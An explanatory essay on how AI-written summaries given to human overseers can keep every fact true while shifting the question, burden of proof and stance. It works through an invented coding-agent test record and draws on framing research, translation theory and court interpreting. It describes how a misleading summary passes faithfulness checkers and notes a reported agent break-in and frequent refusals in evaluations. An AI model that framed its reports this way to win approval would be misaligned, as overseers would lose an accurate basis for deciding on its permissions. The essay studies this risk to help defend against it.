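# Frame preservation when AI systems condense evidence for human overseers

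## How a summary can keep the facts and change the question

Frame preservation requires a summary used for making decisions to leave its reader with the same question as the full record would, with the same side having to prove its case and the evidence pointing the same way. This matters for supervising AI systems because people increasingly read a language model's summary of the evidence instead of the evidence itself. Even if every sentence in that summary is true, it can lead the reader to settle a different question from the one that needed settling.

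Supervision of this kind is part of scalable oversight, which covers methods that let people supervise AI work too large or too difficult for them to check unaided. Size and difficulty are separate problems, and definitions tend to stress one or the other. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) presents two of these definitions together. Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016 about making effective use of limited human oversight in training AI models. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) is about difficulty, specifically how people can supervise systems that may outperform them at most of the skills a task requires.

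The Anthropic paper also describes a first experiment in which participants could question an unreliable AI assistant by chat while taking two tests, one of broad knowledge and one of reading under a time limit. They did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they did without it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) re-examined these data in *Confirmation bias* and suspect that participants did better because they answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest, rather than because they questioned it skilfully. Consistent with this, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the assistant on the knowledge test were less likely to answer correctly. In a new study by the same group, participants who researched an AI system's answers online grew more confident in them, including the wrong ones. People who defer to a system's answers may well defer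 to its choice of question too.

### Why overseers read summaries

Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output is likely to overwhelm human overseers long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) offers some support, reporting that coding agents in the company's research organisation put in 3.1 workdays for every human workday by mid-August 2026, up from less than one before June. People there still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system, so they have far more to take in before each decision.

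Records of what AI agents do can be too long for people to read in full. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 transcripts from one set of cybersecurity tests, each the log of one attempt at one task. Many ran past 10,000 words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 670 hours to read a thousand transcripts of that length. In Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), a researcher commenting on an OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face, an online AI library, says agents generate so much activity that people cannot realistically monitor it without more AI.

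Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who barely looks at raw code any more and describes colleagues as depending on models "even to perceive the world". OpenAI's Maja Trębacz writes in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that a model reviews every proposed code change in the company's internal repositories, and that people have begun to rely on that review as their check. They risk taking the model's approval as proof that the code is safe, though Trębacz thinks this problem is not yet prominent.

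An overseer is the person who reads condensed evidence and has to decide or approve something, and the source record is the full evidence behind it. Condensed evidence can be a single number, such as the pass rate that the UK AI Security Institute reports as the main figure from its tests. Here, the pass rate is the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. When the institute's staff read the transcripts, they found that one of the nine models had refused to engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. The pass rate was arithmetically correct, but it showed what the model had done, and a reader would have taken it as a measure of what the model could do. The staff concluded that they could not say whether the model could solve tasks it had never tried.

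### Two true summaries of one record

In this invented example, overseers at a software company have to answer the question "Has it been shown that this coding agent can safely be given write access to production systems?" Write access would let the agent change the live software that customers use.

The source record holds 400 test runs, and the agent broke a rule in 12 of them. An automatic check stopped 9 of these violations before they took effect. The 3 that got through were all in the 40 long tasks, a rate of 7.5%. Of the four people who reviewed the runs, three would grant access and one would not.

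A first summary, the question-first summary, runs:

> The question is whether the evidence shows that the agent can safely be given write access to production systems. The agent broke a rule in 12 of 400 test runs. An automatic check stopped 9 of the violations. The 3 that got through all occurred in the 40 long tasks (7.5% of those). Three of the four reviewers would grant access, and one would not.

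A second, the 97% summary, is a little shorter:

> 97% of runs kept to the rules. An automatic check stopped 9 of the 12 violations. The other 3, under 1% of all runs, occurred only in long tasks. Three of four reviewers found no sufficient reason to refuse access.

Both contain only true statements. Even the last sentence of the 97% summary holds, since a reviewer who would grant access has found no sufficient reason to refuse it. Line by line, this is what changed:

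| Question-first summary | 97% summary | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Opens with the question about safety | Opens with the success rate | The reader meets a favourable number before knowing what it is supposed to settle |
| "broke a rule in 12 of 400 test runs" | "97% of runs kept to the rules" | The same quantity, counted from the other side |
| "3 got through" | "The other 3" | The reader has to infer that these violations took effect |
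| "among the 40 long tasks (7.5% of those)" | "under 1% of all runs, occurred only in long tasks" | The comparison group grows from 40 to 400, and "only" makes a cluster of failures sound like a limit on them |
| "would grant access; one dissents" | "found no sufficient reason to refuse access" | The dissent survives only as subtraction, and refusal is now what needs a reason |

The change in the last row does the most damage because it reverses the effect of thin evidence. When the evidence is thin, an overseer could honestly answer "no" both to whether safety has been shown and to whether there is evidence for refusing access. The first "no" keeps the agent out, while the second lets it in.

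The evidence on long tasks, which matters most here, is thin. With three failures in 40 tasks, the usual 95% interval for the true failure rate runs from under 2% to about 20%. An overseer who works this out has good reason to say that nobody has yet shown the agent to be safe on long tasks. The 97% summary leaves out the number 40, so an overseer who reads only the summary can't calculate the interval.

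### What a faithfulness check finds

A summary is factually faithful when the source record supports every statement in it. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) states that a single unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. A checker that applies this strict rule splits the summary into sentences or smaller claims, marks each one 1 if the source supports it and 0 if not, and gives the whole summary the lowest mark. A three-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence scores 0, where an average would give 0.67.

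Suppose a summary of the coding-agent record contained the sentence "The automatic check stopped all 12 violations." The record contradicts it, so the summary fails under the strict rule. These checks exist to catch false statements, but people apply the rule more loosely than its designers assume. Zhang and colleagues compared human verdicts on whole summaries from four benchmarks with sentence-by-sentence verdicts from five language models. On two benchmarks, the human verdicts followed the average of the sentence verdicts more closely than the minimum for all five models. On the other two, this held for three of the five. An annotator then reread 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries people had passed as faithful, and found that the source did not support 61 of them.

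A flawless checker would still pass the 97% summary. It has four sentences, and the record supports each one.

Omissions get through for a similar reason. Under the annotation guidelines in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025), a sentence counts as consistent even if it omits some or all of the source's details or replaces a specific term with a broader one. This is sensible because a summary can't keep every detail, but it also makes "long tasks" as acceptable as "the 40 long tasks". Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) note in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that an omission leaves no words in the summary for a checker to inspect.

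Their own detector therefore works by altering the source. Someone picks a fact, and the researchers replace it in the source with a plausible alternative, such as "two thirds" for "three quarters", but leave the summary unchanged. They then measure how much this lowers the probability that a language model assigns to the summary. A large drop suggests that the summary depends on the fact. They tested this on 80 pairs of summaries, with the chosen fact present in one summary of each pair and absent from the other. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the detector reached between 0.76 and 0.83, compared with 0.64 for the best rival that used only the text. Much of the advantage disappeared when the researchers adjusted a simpler version of the score for its sensitivity to harmless rewording. The adjusted version reached only about 0.6.

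Somebody still has to choose which fact to look for. An overseer who knew the record could list "7.5% of long tasks", but would be less likely to list the question that the overseers have to decide, because it is not one of the findings.

### Frame, reframing and stance

The 97% summary leaves out the frame, which is the question, reference point, emphasis and wording through which a text presents its facts. Framing has long been studied in news coverage. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined it as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient (easier to notice, understand or remember). The selection promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it or what to do about it. For an overseer, the definition of the problem matters most, because a reader who assumes that refusal is what needs justifying will weigh everything else on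 that basis.

The more recent *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (Daffara, Padó and Ceron, 2026) describes framing as selecting what to present, focusing on some of it, and embedding, which means presenting one piece of information as a part and another as the whole. The writer of the 97% summary selects by leaving out the number of long tasks, focuses by putting the success rate at the top, and embeds by presenting the 3 violations as part of 400 runs instead of 40 tasks.

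A summary reframes its source record when it changes the frame but its stated facts stay true. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) treat framing as meaning beyond the stated facts, and argue that the usual measures of a summary's quality (factuality, coherence and coverage) do not capture it. Their examples include a pair of news summaries about meat sold in South Africa.

When a summary changes the frame, it can also change the stance, which is the position a text takes on a question (for, against or undecided) and how firmly it takes it. *Rethinking stance detection* (2025) quotes the linguists Biber and Finegan, who counted a writer's commitment to the content of a message as part of stance, along with attitudes, feelings and judgments. Stance is separate from tone. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) gives the example "The policy is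 harsh but necessary", which is negative in tone but supportive in stance.

Daffara and colleagues stress that stance also needs a target, such as a person, a policy or a claim. Changing the question changes the target, which is why it can have a large effect with little rewriting. The invented record is divided on the claim that the agent has been shown to be safe. It is encouraging about short tasks, doubtful about long ones, and includes a dissent. The target of the 97% summary is instead the case for refusing access, and its stance is fairly firmly against it. A program that scored both summaries for positive and negative words might detect a somewhat more positive tone but miss the change of target.

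Omission and reframing overlap, but either can occur without the other. Entman observed that what a frame leaves out defines it along with what it includes, and the 97% summary works partly by leaving out the number of long tasks. If "There were 40 long tasks" were added to the end, a careful reader could recover the 7.5%, but the summary would still open with the success rate and present refusal as the option that needs defending. Deleting the last sentence of the question-first summary would remove the reviewers' split, which is a serious loss, but the reader would still know exactly what there is to decide.

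The 97% summary would not necessarily sway a given overseer. Entman warned that a frame in a text does not guarantee influence on its readers, because salience depends on what they already have in mind. An overseer who has spent a week on the question of write access may fill in the missing question without noticing that the summary omits it, but one who approves thirty such requests a day probably won't think of it.

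Reframing does not require an intent to deceive. Entman allowed that framing judgments can be unconscious, and described journalists who follow the rules of objective reporting and still pass on one dominant frame. A language model told to condense the test results into four sentences could easily produce the 97% summary, because a success rate is an obvious way to open a report on tests and the instruction does not mention write access. A tired engineer could write the same summary, as could someone who badly wanted the agent approved, and an overseer who has only the text could not tell which of the three wrote it.

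## Which changes of wording change a reader's decision

The 97% summary differs from the question-first summary in five places, and some of those differences are more likely than others to change an overseer's decision. Psychologists have measured the effects of such wording changes for decades, mostly by giving people short texts about diseases, food or medical treatments. None of the experiments below involved a coding agent, so applying their results to oversight is an analogy, although the wording changes are often the same.

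Some changes of wording that affect decisions are equivalency framing, which describes the same quantity in logically equivalent ways, such as 97% success or 3% failure. Others are emphasis framing, which makes some true considerations more prominent than others. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) illustrates emphasis framing with an example from the political scientist James Druckman, in which government help for the poor is presented either as a humanitarian act or as a matter of public spending. Someone who answers differently under those two descriptions may simply have thought of different considerations, but different answers to 97% success and 3% failure are harder to defend.

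### The disease problem

The best-known test of equivalency framing is in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). Students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia had to imagine that the US was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and choose between two programmes to combat it. One group read the programmes' outcomes described as lives saved, and the other read them described as deaths.

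| Version | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | 200 people will be saved: 72% chose this | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is: 28% |
| Deaths (155 students) | 400 people will die: 22% chose this | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 do: 78% |

Saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die, so both wordings of the certain option describe the same outcome, as do both wordings of the gamble. Yet support for the certain option was 50 percentage points lower when the outcomes were described as deaths rather than lives saved. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal in preference among university faculty and physicians.

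They explain it with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further life gained or lost counts for a little less than the one before. A square root gives a rough idea of how this works. If saving 200 people is worth √200, or about 14.1, then a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth a third of √600, or about 8.2, and the certain option wins. With deaths, the certain loss of 400 people counts as −20 and a two-in-three chance of losing 600 as about −16.3, so the gamble wins. The wording matters because "saved" counts from everyone dying and "die" counts from everyone living. (The full theory also adjusts the probabilities, which this sketch leaves out.)

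Later studies usually find the effect, but it is smaller than in 1981. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, repeated thirteen psychological effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples, and the disease problem was among those that replicated. Kühberger gives its size there as d = 0.60, meaning the two groups differed by 0.60 standard deviations. A survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries found an effect of about the same size. Meta-analyses of a wider range of framing tasks found smaller effects, 0.31 in 1998 and 0.52 in a 2018 update that corrected for publication bias. An analysis of more than 40 studies modelled on the disease problem found that 63% of people chose the certain option when it was described as a gain and 41% when it was described as a loss, a gap of 22 points, which is less than half the original one.

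Some attempts to replicate the framing effect fail. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, asked 1,000 Americans in 2020 to choose between ways of loosening COVID restrictions and found that the wording shifted their choices by only about 5 points, which could easily be chance. One possible reason is that people think harder about a danger they are living through. However, the shift was larger, about 20 points, among respondents who knew someone who had died of COVID, though this estimate is also uncertain because there were few of them. Most other replications during the pandemic also found the effect.

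### Single figures, appeals and partial guarantees

The disease problem is an example of risky-choice framing. *All Frames Are Not Created Equal* (Levin, Schneider and Gaeth, 1998) distinguishes this type from two others. Attribute framing describes one property of one thing in positive or negative terms. Goal framing presents either the benefits of doing something or the disadvantages of not doing it.

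Test reports are full of attribute framing. In the standard example, people judge minced beef less greasy, better in quality and better tasting when the label says "75% lean" than when it says "25% fat" (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024, *The Psychology of Framing*). Kühberger knows of only one meta-analysis in this area, covering 25 studies of food. The overall effect was 0.47, with a large effect on attitudes (0.82) and almost none on what people intended to do (0.05). Despite that low figure for intentions, medical decisions suggest that framing can affect actions such as an overseer's approval. *Framing effects and rationality*, by Sher and McKenzie, describes as robust the finding that people are more likely to accept a treatment with an 80% five-year survival rate than one with a 20% mortality rate.

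Goal framing has much weaker support. In one study that Flusberg and colleagues describe, female students read a booklet about either the benefits of the HPV vaccine or the risks of going without it. The booklet about risks made them more likely to plan on getting vaccinated, but only if they reported multiple partners and rarely used contraception. Across meta-analyses, Kühberger finds very small and mostly insignificant effects, with d around 0.10 for persuasion. *In COVID-19 health messaging, loss framing increases anxiety* (2022) reports data from 15,929 people in 84 countries, who became more anxious when messages were about losses. A summary that says access would save engineers time probably leads to much the same decision as one that says refusal would make them lose time.

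Tversky and Kahneman also describe a wording change that would be easy to make in a safety summary. They cite an unpublished study by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein about a vaccine that cuts the risk of a disease from 20% to 10%. People liked the vaccine better when it was described as fully protecting against one of two equally likely virus strains than when it was described as working in half of all cases. A summary of the coding agent's record could make the same change by truthfully saying, "No violation got through in any of the 360 shorter tasks." This is worth knowing, but it sounds like a guarantee, and an overseer who is about to grant access for tasks of every length needs the overall risk.

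### Words that point one way

A summary writer may also replace numbers with words. "The agent is unlikely to break a rule" and "There is a small chance that the agent will break a rule" can both describe a probability of 3%. "A small chance" directs attention to the event happening, while "unlikely" directs it to the event not happening. The psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun call this difference directionality.

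"There is a small chance that the agent will break a rule" and "It is unlikely that the agent will break a rule" lead readers to look for different evidence. If we add "because" to each sentence, the first is naturally completed with a cause of violations, such as the length of some tasks, and the second with something that prevents them, such as careful training. In experiments published in 1999, Teigen and Brun found that people were much more willing to recommend a treatment when there was "some possibility" that it would help than when its success was "quite uncertain", although both phrases suggested similar probabilities.

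People also answer differently when asked about forbidding something rather than allowing it. In a 1941 survey experiment by Rugg, 62% of respondents asked whether the US should allow speeches against democracy said no, but only 46% of those asked whether it should forbid such speeches said yes. Refusing to allow something amounts to forbidding it, so these figures should match. The 16-point gap suggests that many people wanted a stronger reason to forbid than to withhold permission. Klein and colleagues repeated this experiment, among others, in 36 new samples. The effect was larger than in the original, although its size varied between samples.

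The 97% summary makes a similar change by replacing the case for granting access with the case for refusing it. The effect on an overseer could be larger than in the survey, because the two questions about write access, unlike those in the survey, are not logically equivalent.

### Favourable spin in cancer research

Most of these experiments change a word or a number, but summarising a long record involves many choices at once. A trial with clinicians comes closer to that situation. Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, selected published cancer trials whose main result was not statistically significant but whose abstracts had spin, meaning that they made the treatment look more beneficial than the results showed. They wrote a second version of each abstract without the spin, then randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read one abstract,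 150 with spin and 150 without. The clinicians had experience writing up trials, running them or reviewing grant applications.

The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* lists the forms of spin in the abstracts. Some failed to identify the main outcome, some reported only the secondary outcomes that reached significance, and some concentrated on a favourable subgroup. An abstract can do any of these while making only true statements. Other abstracts had spin in their conclusions, which may have gone beyond the evidence, so the trial does not separate the effect of reframing from the effect of overstatement.

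Clinicians rated whether the treatment would benefit patients on a scale from 0 to 10, giving an average of 3.6 with spin and 2.9 without. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.07 to 1.35, so the true effect could be very small. That interval implies a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Clinicians who read the spin also rated the trial as less rigorous (4.5 against 5.1) and were more interested in reading the full article (5.1 against 4.3). They may have sensed a problem and still come away with a better opinion of the treatment. Wanting to read the full article is a good response, but an overseer with thousands of transcripts can't read each one in full.

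Patients and caregivers in Boutron's *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news stories*, who read news stories about treatments, reacted more strongly to spin than the clinicians did. It raised their average scores by 1.7, 1.8 and 2.3 points in the three trials, or roughly 0.7 to 0.9 standard deviations. Expertise may have protected the clinicians, but they also read a different kind of text.

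### Whether readers are making a mistake

Tversky and Kahneman regard reversals like the one in the disease problem as failures of rational choice because they violate description invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions of a choice should lead to the same decision. They compare these reversals to a visual illusion in which two mountains seem to swap heights when the viewer moves.

Sher and McKenzie reply that readers can infer what a writer knows or thinks from the wording the writer chose. In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006), they call two descriptions information-equivalent when the choice between them supports no inference relevant to the decision. On this view, responding differently to two logically equivalent descriptions can be reasonable if they are not information-equivalent.

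They tested this with a die. For some participants it had five black sides and one white side, and for others one black side and five white. Each participant rolled it six times and described the outcome. When black came up three times, 83% of those whose die had one black side described the result in terms of black, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. People tended to name the colour that had come up more often than they expected. A listener who knew nothing about the die, and thought both kinds equally likely, could then work out the probability that black was the rare colour after hearing "black three out of six":

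0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36) ≈ 0.70

"White three out of six" would lower it to 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.64) ≈ 0.21. The two descriptions are logically equivalent, but a sensible listener learns something different from each.

Speakers can also reveal an opinion in this way. In another of Sher and McKenzie's experiments, participants read about a research team and then described it to a supervisor. The team was either brilliant or hopeless, but its share of successful projects was the same in both versions. Participants were much more likely to use the success rate when describing the brilliant team. A reader who sees a success rate therefore has some reason to think the writer was impressed.

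People who are good at reading between the lines can be more susceptible to framing. *How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested sentences such as "Girls do just as well as boys at math", which imply that boys set the standard. Participants who were better at detecting that kind of implication were more likely to judge the group named as the standard to be naturally better at maths. Framing effects therefore probably don't come only from carelessness, since the skill involved also helps people understand each other.

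This defence works best for attribute framing. Sher and McKenzie say they do not know whether it explains the disease problem. In their preliminary evidence, 81% of people who preferred the certain option described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. The psychologist David Mandel suggests another possible explanation, that the effect depends on imprecise language, since "200 people will be saved" might mean at least 200. Joe and Leif ran a replication and concluded in *Exactly* (2013) that the effect survives precise wording.

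Some framing effects are hard to excuse. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two choices to make together. In the first, most took a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of winning $1,000. In the second, most took a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. The 73% who made both of these choices ended up with a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better whatever happens. When another 86 people saw the combined figures, all of them picked the better pair. An overseer who approves permissions one summary at a time could make the same kind of mistake, by accepting a set of permissions they would have refused as a package.

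### When a model chose the frame

The information leakage argument depends on speakers' wording varying with what they know or think. Suppose, borrowing figures from the die experiment, that engineers who trust a coding agent open the report with the success rate 83% of the time, and engineers who doubt it do so 36% of the time. An overseer who starts with even odds and then reads "97% of runs kept to the rules" can reasonably conclude that there is about a 70% chance the writer trusts the agent.

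Suppose a language model wrote the report, and it opens 90% of its reports with a success rate, whether the record is reassuring or alarming. The calculation becomes 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.90), which is 50%, so the choice of opening gives the overseer no evidence beyond the figure itself. But an overseer who reads the sentence as if an engineer had written it will still move to 70%, because they will infer a favourable judgement that nobody made.

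A model's choice of frame could still be informative, because models may have learned from human writing to describe good results in terms of success. An overseer can only tell how informative the frame is by comparing what the same model writes about records of different quality, which is one reason to run experiments on AI-written summaries. The frame also depends on the model's instructions. If a product manager asks the model to summarise why the agent is ready for production, a favourable opening reflects the request and is weak evidence about the test runs.

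Leong (2018) predicted that when speakers and listeners have conflicting interests, speakers will stop choosing frames in the usual way and listeners will stop drawing the usual inferences. But listeners can adjust only if they know about the conflict, and an overseer reading a model's account of its own work may not know whether training rewarded the model for winning approval.

### When the effects shrink

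In 2001, Druckman tested a version of the disease problem that described the certain option as saving 200 people and letting 400 die, and the framing effect disappeared. Kühberger points out that this could be because readers saw both words, "saving" and "die", or because they saw both numbers. The sentence "388 runs kept to the rules and 12 broke one" gives an overseer both descriptions and both numbers, so the distinction hardly matters for a summary writer.

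*Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* tested 81 combinations of descriptions with samples of 906 and 521 people. Whether a description included only positive information, only negative information or both considerably affected people's choices, but some framing effect remained. Gaines also included a version that gave both lives saved and deaths, which made the certain option more popular than either one-sided version did. Describing both sides therefore does not necessarily produce a result midway between those of the one-sided versions.

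Druckman's *Using Credible Advice to Overcome Framing Effects* (2001) found that framing effects weakened when people also had advice from a source they considered credible. In experiments he published in 2004, the effects weakened when people saw the opposing frame or discussed the problem with others who had read a different version. Two overseers who compare notes on differently worded summaries might get a similar benefit. A second opinion is less useful if it comes from someone who has read only the same summary or from the model that wrote it.

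Individual differences are a less reliable safeguard. Peters and Levin found that the frame had a large direct effect on less numerate people, while the choices of highly numerate people followed almost entirely from how attractive they found each option (*Dissecting the risky-choice framing effect*, 2008). Kühberger's review of the wider literature reports only small effects of numeracy and no consistent link between thinking style and susceptibility to framing. Time pressure tends to enlarge framing effects and deliberation to reduce them, so an overseer with thirty requests to approve in a day may be more susceptible.

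Noticing the wording does not always help either. In the maths experiment by Holmes and colleagues, participants who cited the comparison between girls and boys as an influence on their judgement were less affected by its order. In a second experiment, which compared groups with no reputation for being good or bad at maths, noticing the comparison did not reduce the effect. People seem to discount a frame when it suggests something they already object to. Few overseers hold strong views about success rates, so noticing how a rate is framed may not help them.

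### What to check first

No experiment has compared all these changes on a single decision, and the effect sizes come from very different tasks. With that caution, an overseer could reasonably check a summary in this order:

1. Whether it changes the question or the side that has to prove its case. The allow/forbid effect is large and has held up in replication, and printing extra figures will not repair a changed question.
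2. What it leaves out or pushes into the background, especially the number of cases behind a percentage and the results outside a favourable subgroup. Spin moved experienced clinicians only modestly, but a reader who has only the summary cannot recover what is missing.
3. Whether it gives only successes or only failures. In choices between a safe and a risky option this can shift more than 20 people in 100, but the repair is cheap, because the writer can print both numbers.
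4. Whether words such as "unlikely" stand in for a probability, or a comparison quietly makes one side the standard. A number next to the word at least lets the reader see how large the risk is.
5. Whether it appeals to the benefits of acting or the costs of not acting. The measured effects are so small that an overseer with limited time can usually skip this check.

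## What translators and court interpreters mean by an equivalent text

Translators have long had to decide when one text can stand in for another, a relation they call equivalence. Much of their disagreement is about the respect in which the two texts should have the same value. An overseer comparing the 97% summary with the test record faces the same problem, because the two agree on the facts and the overseer must decide what else should match. Researchers studying court interpreting have added evidence to the theory by recording what interpreters change in lawyers' questions and witnesses' answers, and by measuring how mock jurors react.

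### Equivalent in what respect?

The American linguist Eugene Nida, who organised Bible translations, held that no translation can match its original in every detail. In *Principles of Correspondence*, Nida (1964) quotes a comparison of the translator to a debtor who must pay "not with the same money, but the same sum". He distinguishes two kinds of equivalence. A translator who aims at formal equivalence matches the form and content of the original as closely as possible, sentence for sentence and concept for concept. A translator who aims at dynamic equivalence tries to give new readers substantially the same relationship to the message as the first readers had.

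Nida illustrates the difference between formal and dynamic equivalence with a line from Paul's letter to the Romans, "greet one another with a holy kiss". A formal translator keeps the kiss and explains in a footnote that people greeted each other this way. J. B. Phillips, translating for modern English readers, wrote "give one another a hearty handshake all around". Nida thinks the right choice depends on the message, the purpose and the audience, and he expects the most adaptation when the translator wants readers to act. An overseer has to act on a summary, so by Nida's dynamic standard it should leave the overseer about as willing to grant write access as the full record would.

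The linguist J. C. Catford focused on grammar. In *Translation Shifts* (1965), he defines a shift as a departure from formal correspondence in translation. For example, "John loves Mary" becomes "Tha gradh aig Iain air Mairi" in Gaelic, which is word for word "Is love at John on Mary". The verb becomes a noun, but a Gaelic reader learns the same thing about John.

Some shifts preserve the meaning. In a Russian passage that Catford discusses, the writer asks what a man did in ten years, then asks again with a verb form that marks the action as complete. English has no matching form, so Catford uses a different verb, "achieved", in the second question. Other shifts lose part of the meaning. Munday (2016), in *Introducing Translation Studies*, illustrates Catford's idea with "he searched through my belongings", translated into Spanish as "examinó mi bolso" (he examined my bag). The difference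 may not matter in a novel, but a court deciding whether a search was lawful would want to know how much the man searched. Counting shifts therefore shows how far a translation departs from the original, but someone still has to judge whether each shift matters. Chesterman (2017) adds that Catford's theory, though highly influential, rests mainly on invented examples.

Modulation, a change in point of view, comes closer to reframing. It is one of seven translation procedures that Vinay and Darbelnet (1995), in *A methodology for translation*, order by complexity, from borrowing a foreign word to adapting a whole situation. A standard example is translating "It is not difficult to show" as "Il est facile de démontrer" (It is easy to show). The translation replaces a negative statement with a positive one, much as a summary writer might report 3% failure as 97% success. The French is also slightly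 stronger, because a proof that is not difficult may not be easy either.

The 97% summary contains the reverse change, with "found no sufficient reason to refuse access" in place of "would grant access". A translator can defend a modulation by saying that the literal version sounds odd in the other language. The summary writer could not use this defense because the record and the summary were both in English.

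Juliane House, a German translation scholar, compares texts by function, meaning the use a text has in its situation. Her method, described in *Translation Quality Assessment* (House, 2001), starts with a profile of the original. The analyst notes the text's subject, medium and genre, and the relationship between writer and reader, including the writer's stance towards the content. The analyst then profiles the translation in the same way and compares the two.

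How closely a translation must match the original depends on the kind of translation. Readers of what House calls an overt translation know that the original belongs to another place or time, and the translator should match its wording, register and genre. A covert translation reads like an original, so it has to keep the genre and function, but its wording and register may change. Suppose a German office has a notice reading "Fenster schließen!" ("Close windows!"). "Please remember to close the windows" would be a reasonable covert translation if English-speaking staff respond to a polite request as German staff respond to an order. House wants translators to have evidence of such cultural differences before adjusting for them. She also observes that texts shift frames whenever they move across time and space, so a translator can't prevent the shift by staying close to the original wording.

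Katharina Reiss and Hans Vermeer went further and made the purpose of the translation, its *skopos*, the main standard for judging it. The client often sets this purpose. For example, a French medicine label might read "Ne pas dépasser la dose prescrite". If the client wants a translation for patients, the translator could write "Never take more than your doctor told you to", but if the client wants one for students of French, the translator might prefer "Not to exceed the prescribed dose".

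House objects that this theory reduces the original to an "offer of information" that the translator may accept or reject, and that its supporters never explain how to determine a text's function. Her first objection is serious for AI oversight because the 97% summary would suit a client who wanted the coding agent approved. A purpose-based standard protects the overseer only if the purpose is the overseer's and the summary must also be faithful to the record.

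### The objection that equivalence is impossible

Many translation scholars consider equivalent effect unattainable. Munday reports that Raymond van den Broeck and Robert Larose both thought it impossible, and describes the difficulty of deciding how and on whom to measure the effect, and of getting the same response to one text in two cultures or two centuries. Peter Newmark called success at it "illusory". A modern reader of Homer in English, for example, can't have the experience of an ancient Greek listening to a performance.

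Differences between languages can make equivalence difficult. Qian Hu pointed out that the closest Chinese words for "animal", "vegetable", "mineral" and "monster" all contain *wù*, meaning "object", so a translator who uses all four creates a link between them that the English lacks. Some critics still object to Phillips replacing the kiss with a handshake, although Munday notes that such changes are common. In Arabic translations of Harry Potter, for example, a girl waves and says goodbye instead of kissing Harry on the cheek.

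House also objects that judging a translation by its readers' reactions largely ignores the original. The same objection applies to summaries. An overseer who received only the word "Refuse" might make the same decision as a colleague who had read all 400 test runs, but that word isn't a summary of the runs.

These objections are strong against a demand that two texts be equivalent in every way, but much weaker against a demand for equivalence in named respects for a named purpose. House makes the narrower kind of demand when she specifies the levels at which an overt or covert translation has to match its original. She also quotes Vladimir Ivir's view that equivalence is "relative and not absolute" and emerges from the situation. For the coding agent, the purpose is a decision about write access. The texts must match in the respects that define frame preservation, above all the question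 to be decided, but the writer can change the order, the style and nearly all of the wording.

Equivalence is also easier to measure for these summaries than for translations of Homer. Researchers can give the same decision, in the same week, to overseers who have read the record and overseers who have read the summary, and count how many in each group approve. This still involves subjective judgement, as Munday says any question of equivalence must. But much of that judgement goes into choosing the respects in which equivalence matters, and people can choose those openly before anyone writes the summary.

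### How interpreters weaken lawyers' questions

Interpreters can convey what a speaker wants but lose how forcefully the speaker wants it. Hale, in *Themes and methodological issues in Court Interpreting research*, repeats an example in which an Italian father tells his daughter to call another man an idiot. She instead says, "My father won't accept your offer," which conveys the refusal but leaves out the insult.

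In court, force matters because lawyers choose the form of a question to control the answer. An open question such as "What did you do next?" leaves the witness free. In cross-examination, lawyers prefer to make a statement and have the witness agree, often with a tag such as "did you not?" at the end. Hale gives this example from the linguist Susan Berk-Seligson:

- Defence attorney: "You made a report about this incident, did you not?"
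- Interpreter, in Spanish: "Did you make a report about this incident?"

Both versions are about the same report, and a truthful witness would give the same answer to both. But the attorney asserted that the report existed and left the witness to deny it, whereas the interpreter asked whether it existed. This is a small shift in who bears the burden, similar in kind to asking for reasons to refuse access instead of proof of safety.

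Berk-Seligson (1999), in *The impact of court interpreting on the coerciveness of leading questions*, concludes that interpreters tend systematically to weaken leading questions. Other researchers have counted the changes interpreters make in real trials, and Yi (2024), in *Doing justice to the manner*, counted them in a simulated trial.

| Researcher | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Berk-Seligson | 504 leading questions, one Spanish interpreter | About half inaccurate: the interpreter dropped the leading part or made the question more or less leading |
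| Rigney | 964 questions to one witness in the O. J. Simpson trial, one Spanish interpreter | 40.4% of the Spanish versions deviated, in content or in force |
| Hale | 1,957 questions, 13 Spanish interpreters in New South Wales | Interpreters left out the tag 52% of the time |
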